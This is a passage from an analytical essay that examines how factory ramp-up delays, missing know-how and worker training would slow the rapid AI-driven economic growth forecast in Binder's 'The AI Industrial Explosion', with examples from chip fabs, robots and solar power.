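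Even a severe ramp-up delay adds less than its own length to the doubling time. If new plants produce nothing for their first three years, the doubling time rises from one year to 2.4, because older plants keep building new ones in the meantime. The difference still adds up over a long build-out. Growing 100-fold takes 6.6 years with no ramp-up, about nine years if new plants run at 30% of full output for their first year, and about 16 years if they produce nothing for their first three.

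Three years is a believable figure. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and if every plant took that long, output would double about every 2.6 years. But missing process know-how seems to account for little of that time, so tacit knowledge can't be blamed for the whole slowdown. Binder's construction lags also cover some of the same time, so adding the model's delay to his would count that time twice.

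The model is probably too pessimistic in keeping L the same for every plant. If engineers build what they learn at one plant into the equipment and software of the next, later plants should ramp up faster. But the model leaves out process changes at mature plants. Each major change would start another period of poor output, and an AI that kept finding improvements might make such changes often.

Binder argues that slow adoption of AI would at worst delay rapid growth, and that a few years matter little beside the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. A few years could still matter for competition between countries. He also points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's output. If doubling took 2.4 years, the same head start would give it only about 1.8 times the output. Slower ramp-ups would therefore give rivals and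 governments more time to respond, even if they did not change the economy's eventual size.

### When does a delay become a stop?

In the model, growth stops only if new plants contribute nothing and never improve. If plants never got beyond 30% of their planned net output, the economy would still double every 3.3 years.

A single industry could stop the build-out if it made something essential and its yield never rose. Failure to make a bearing that every machine needs might stop steel production, for example, while failure to purify a drug would not. Even then, the rest of the economy could make up for a low yield by supplying more materials and building more plants. The build-out would stop completely only if the yield were so close to zero that the economy could not make enough of the product, and no substitute were available.

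Existing industries already make everything they need, so somebody has solved each of these problems at least once. A permanent limit on a copied industry would more likely come from failing to train enough people. In Ide's model of experts and novices, the number of experts can grow if automation leaves each expert with work for more than one novice. If each expert has work for exactly one, they train one successor, and total output cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. If there is work for fewer than one novice per expert, some novices never find an expert to work for and acquire no skill.

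In the earlier example of an expert with six novices, the limit appears once machines take over the work of five of the novices. Strangely, more automation makes permanent stagnation more likely. This result assumes that people can learn the skill only by working with an expert. If a machine learned the expert's skill, or novices could learn from recordings and practice, the limit would disappear. The limit would also take generations to have its full effect, whereas Binder's forecast covers about a decade.

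### Copied industries

Intel's later factories come closest to copying a plant without a ramp-up period, because they matched the original line from the first test wafer. If an AI could copy equipment and settings as thoroughly, its delays would come mainly from construction, and missing know-how would add little to Binder's figure of well under two years.

Copying a factory is slower if it depends on experienced people. About half of TSMC's staff in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. With one experienced worker for each new one, the skilled workforce doubles once per training period. Most of the American trainees spent one to two years in Tainan, so the number of fabs staffed this way could double only every one to two years. Each fab might need fewer experts if an AI could answer the newcomers' questions, but the good yields in Arizona do not show how many would be enough.

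A slow chip industry would not necessarily slow everything else by the same amount. A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chipmaking accounts for little of the capital the economy would need, and that a planner could make up for long lead times by building more capacity.

A long delay in one industry would slow overall growth only slightly if that industry is small. Suppose chip plants are 1% of all capital and each produces nothing for its first three years. In an economy that doubles every year, only one chip plant in eight would be old enough to work, so the planner would need eight times as many. The economy's doubling time would rise from 12 months to just under 13. If industries with this delay made up 20% of capital, it would rise to about 19 months.

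The reader was not convinced, because extra plants help only if money can expand such a complicated industry that quickly. Chip plants need lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and the makers of those machines rely on their own skilled workers and suppliers. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones. Neither the comments nor the tables settle this, because the tables group machines too broadly to show a shortage of one specialized kind.

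### New industries

A new industry has to get a first plant working before anyone can copy it. Wei estimates that a new chip process takes five to seven years, including building the capacity and ramping it up. Suppose the first plant takes six years, and each copy then runs at 30% of full output for one year. The industry would be 100 times as large roughly 15 years after it began. If every plant had to repeat the six years, it would take about 29, so learning once and copying the result saves a lot of time even when the first plant is slow.

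An AI might shorten the first stage by building several versions of the plant at once, although this would not make any single version run faster. Neither the AI nor its human competitors would have experienced workers to hire.

The one-year forecast does not depend on most new industries, because Binder's calculation uses methods that already work. If a new industry failed, the economy would lose any speed it might have added, but could keep copying existing industries. Robot-making is the important exception. Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots produced by 2025, and nobody had yet made robots that could do most factory work.

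*The AI Industrial Explosion* has no robot industry to take data from, so it models one as a mixture of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, with the capital needs of a car plant. This assumes that robot-makers would soon be as skilled as car-makers, who have had a century of practice. The tenfold cost increase suggests that if they were not, growth would be much slower but would not stop, provided that the finished robots worked.

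Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. It bases this on learning curves from other industries, which mix the effects of experience with those of investment. *Considerations on Transformative AI and Explosive Growth* points out that the chip industry has grown faster than the world economy for decades and used its own better chips to do so, yet its growth rate has not kept rising. This doesn't count against robots doubling steadily every year, but it is a reason to doubt that their growth would automatically accelerate from there.

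The fastest estimate in Binder's series depends most heavily on know-how that nobody has. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system that could, in about ten days to a month, produce enough energy to copy itself and the factories that make it. The system uses panels built to last only one year and a type of solar cell that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale. The calculation covers the energy and time needed to make each part and allows for decades of engineering advances, but it includes no time for factories that have never run before to reach full production. If the system doubled every two weeks, a plant that took three months to reach a good yield would fall more than six doublings behind. Binder says that chips, robots and other complex machinery might limit growth more than energy would, and that they are harder to analyse from first principles.
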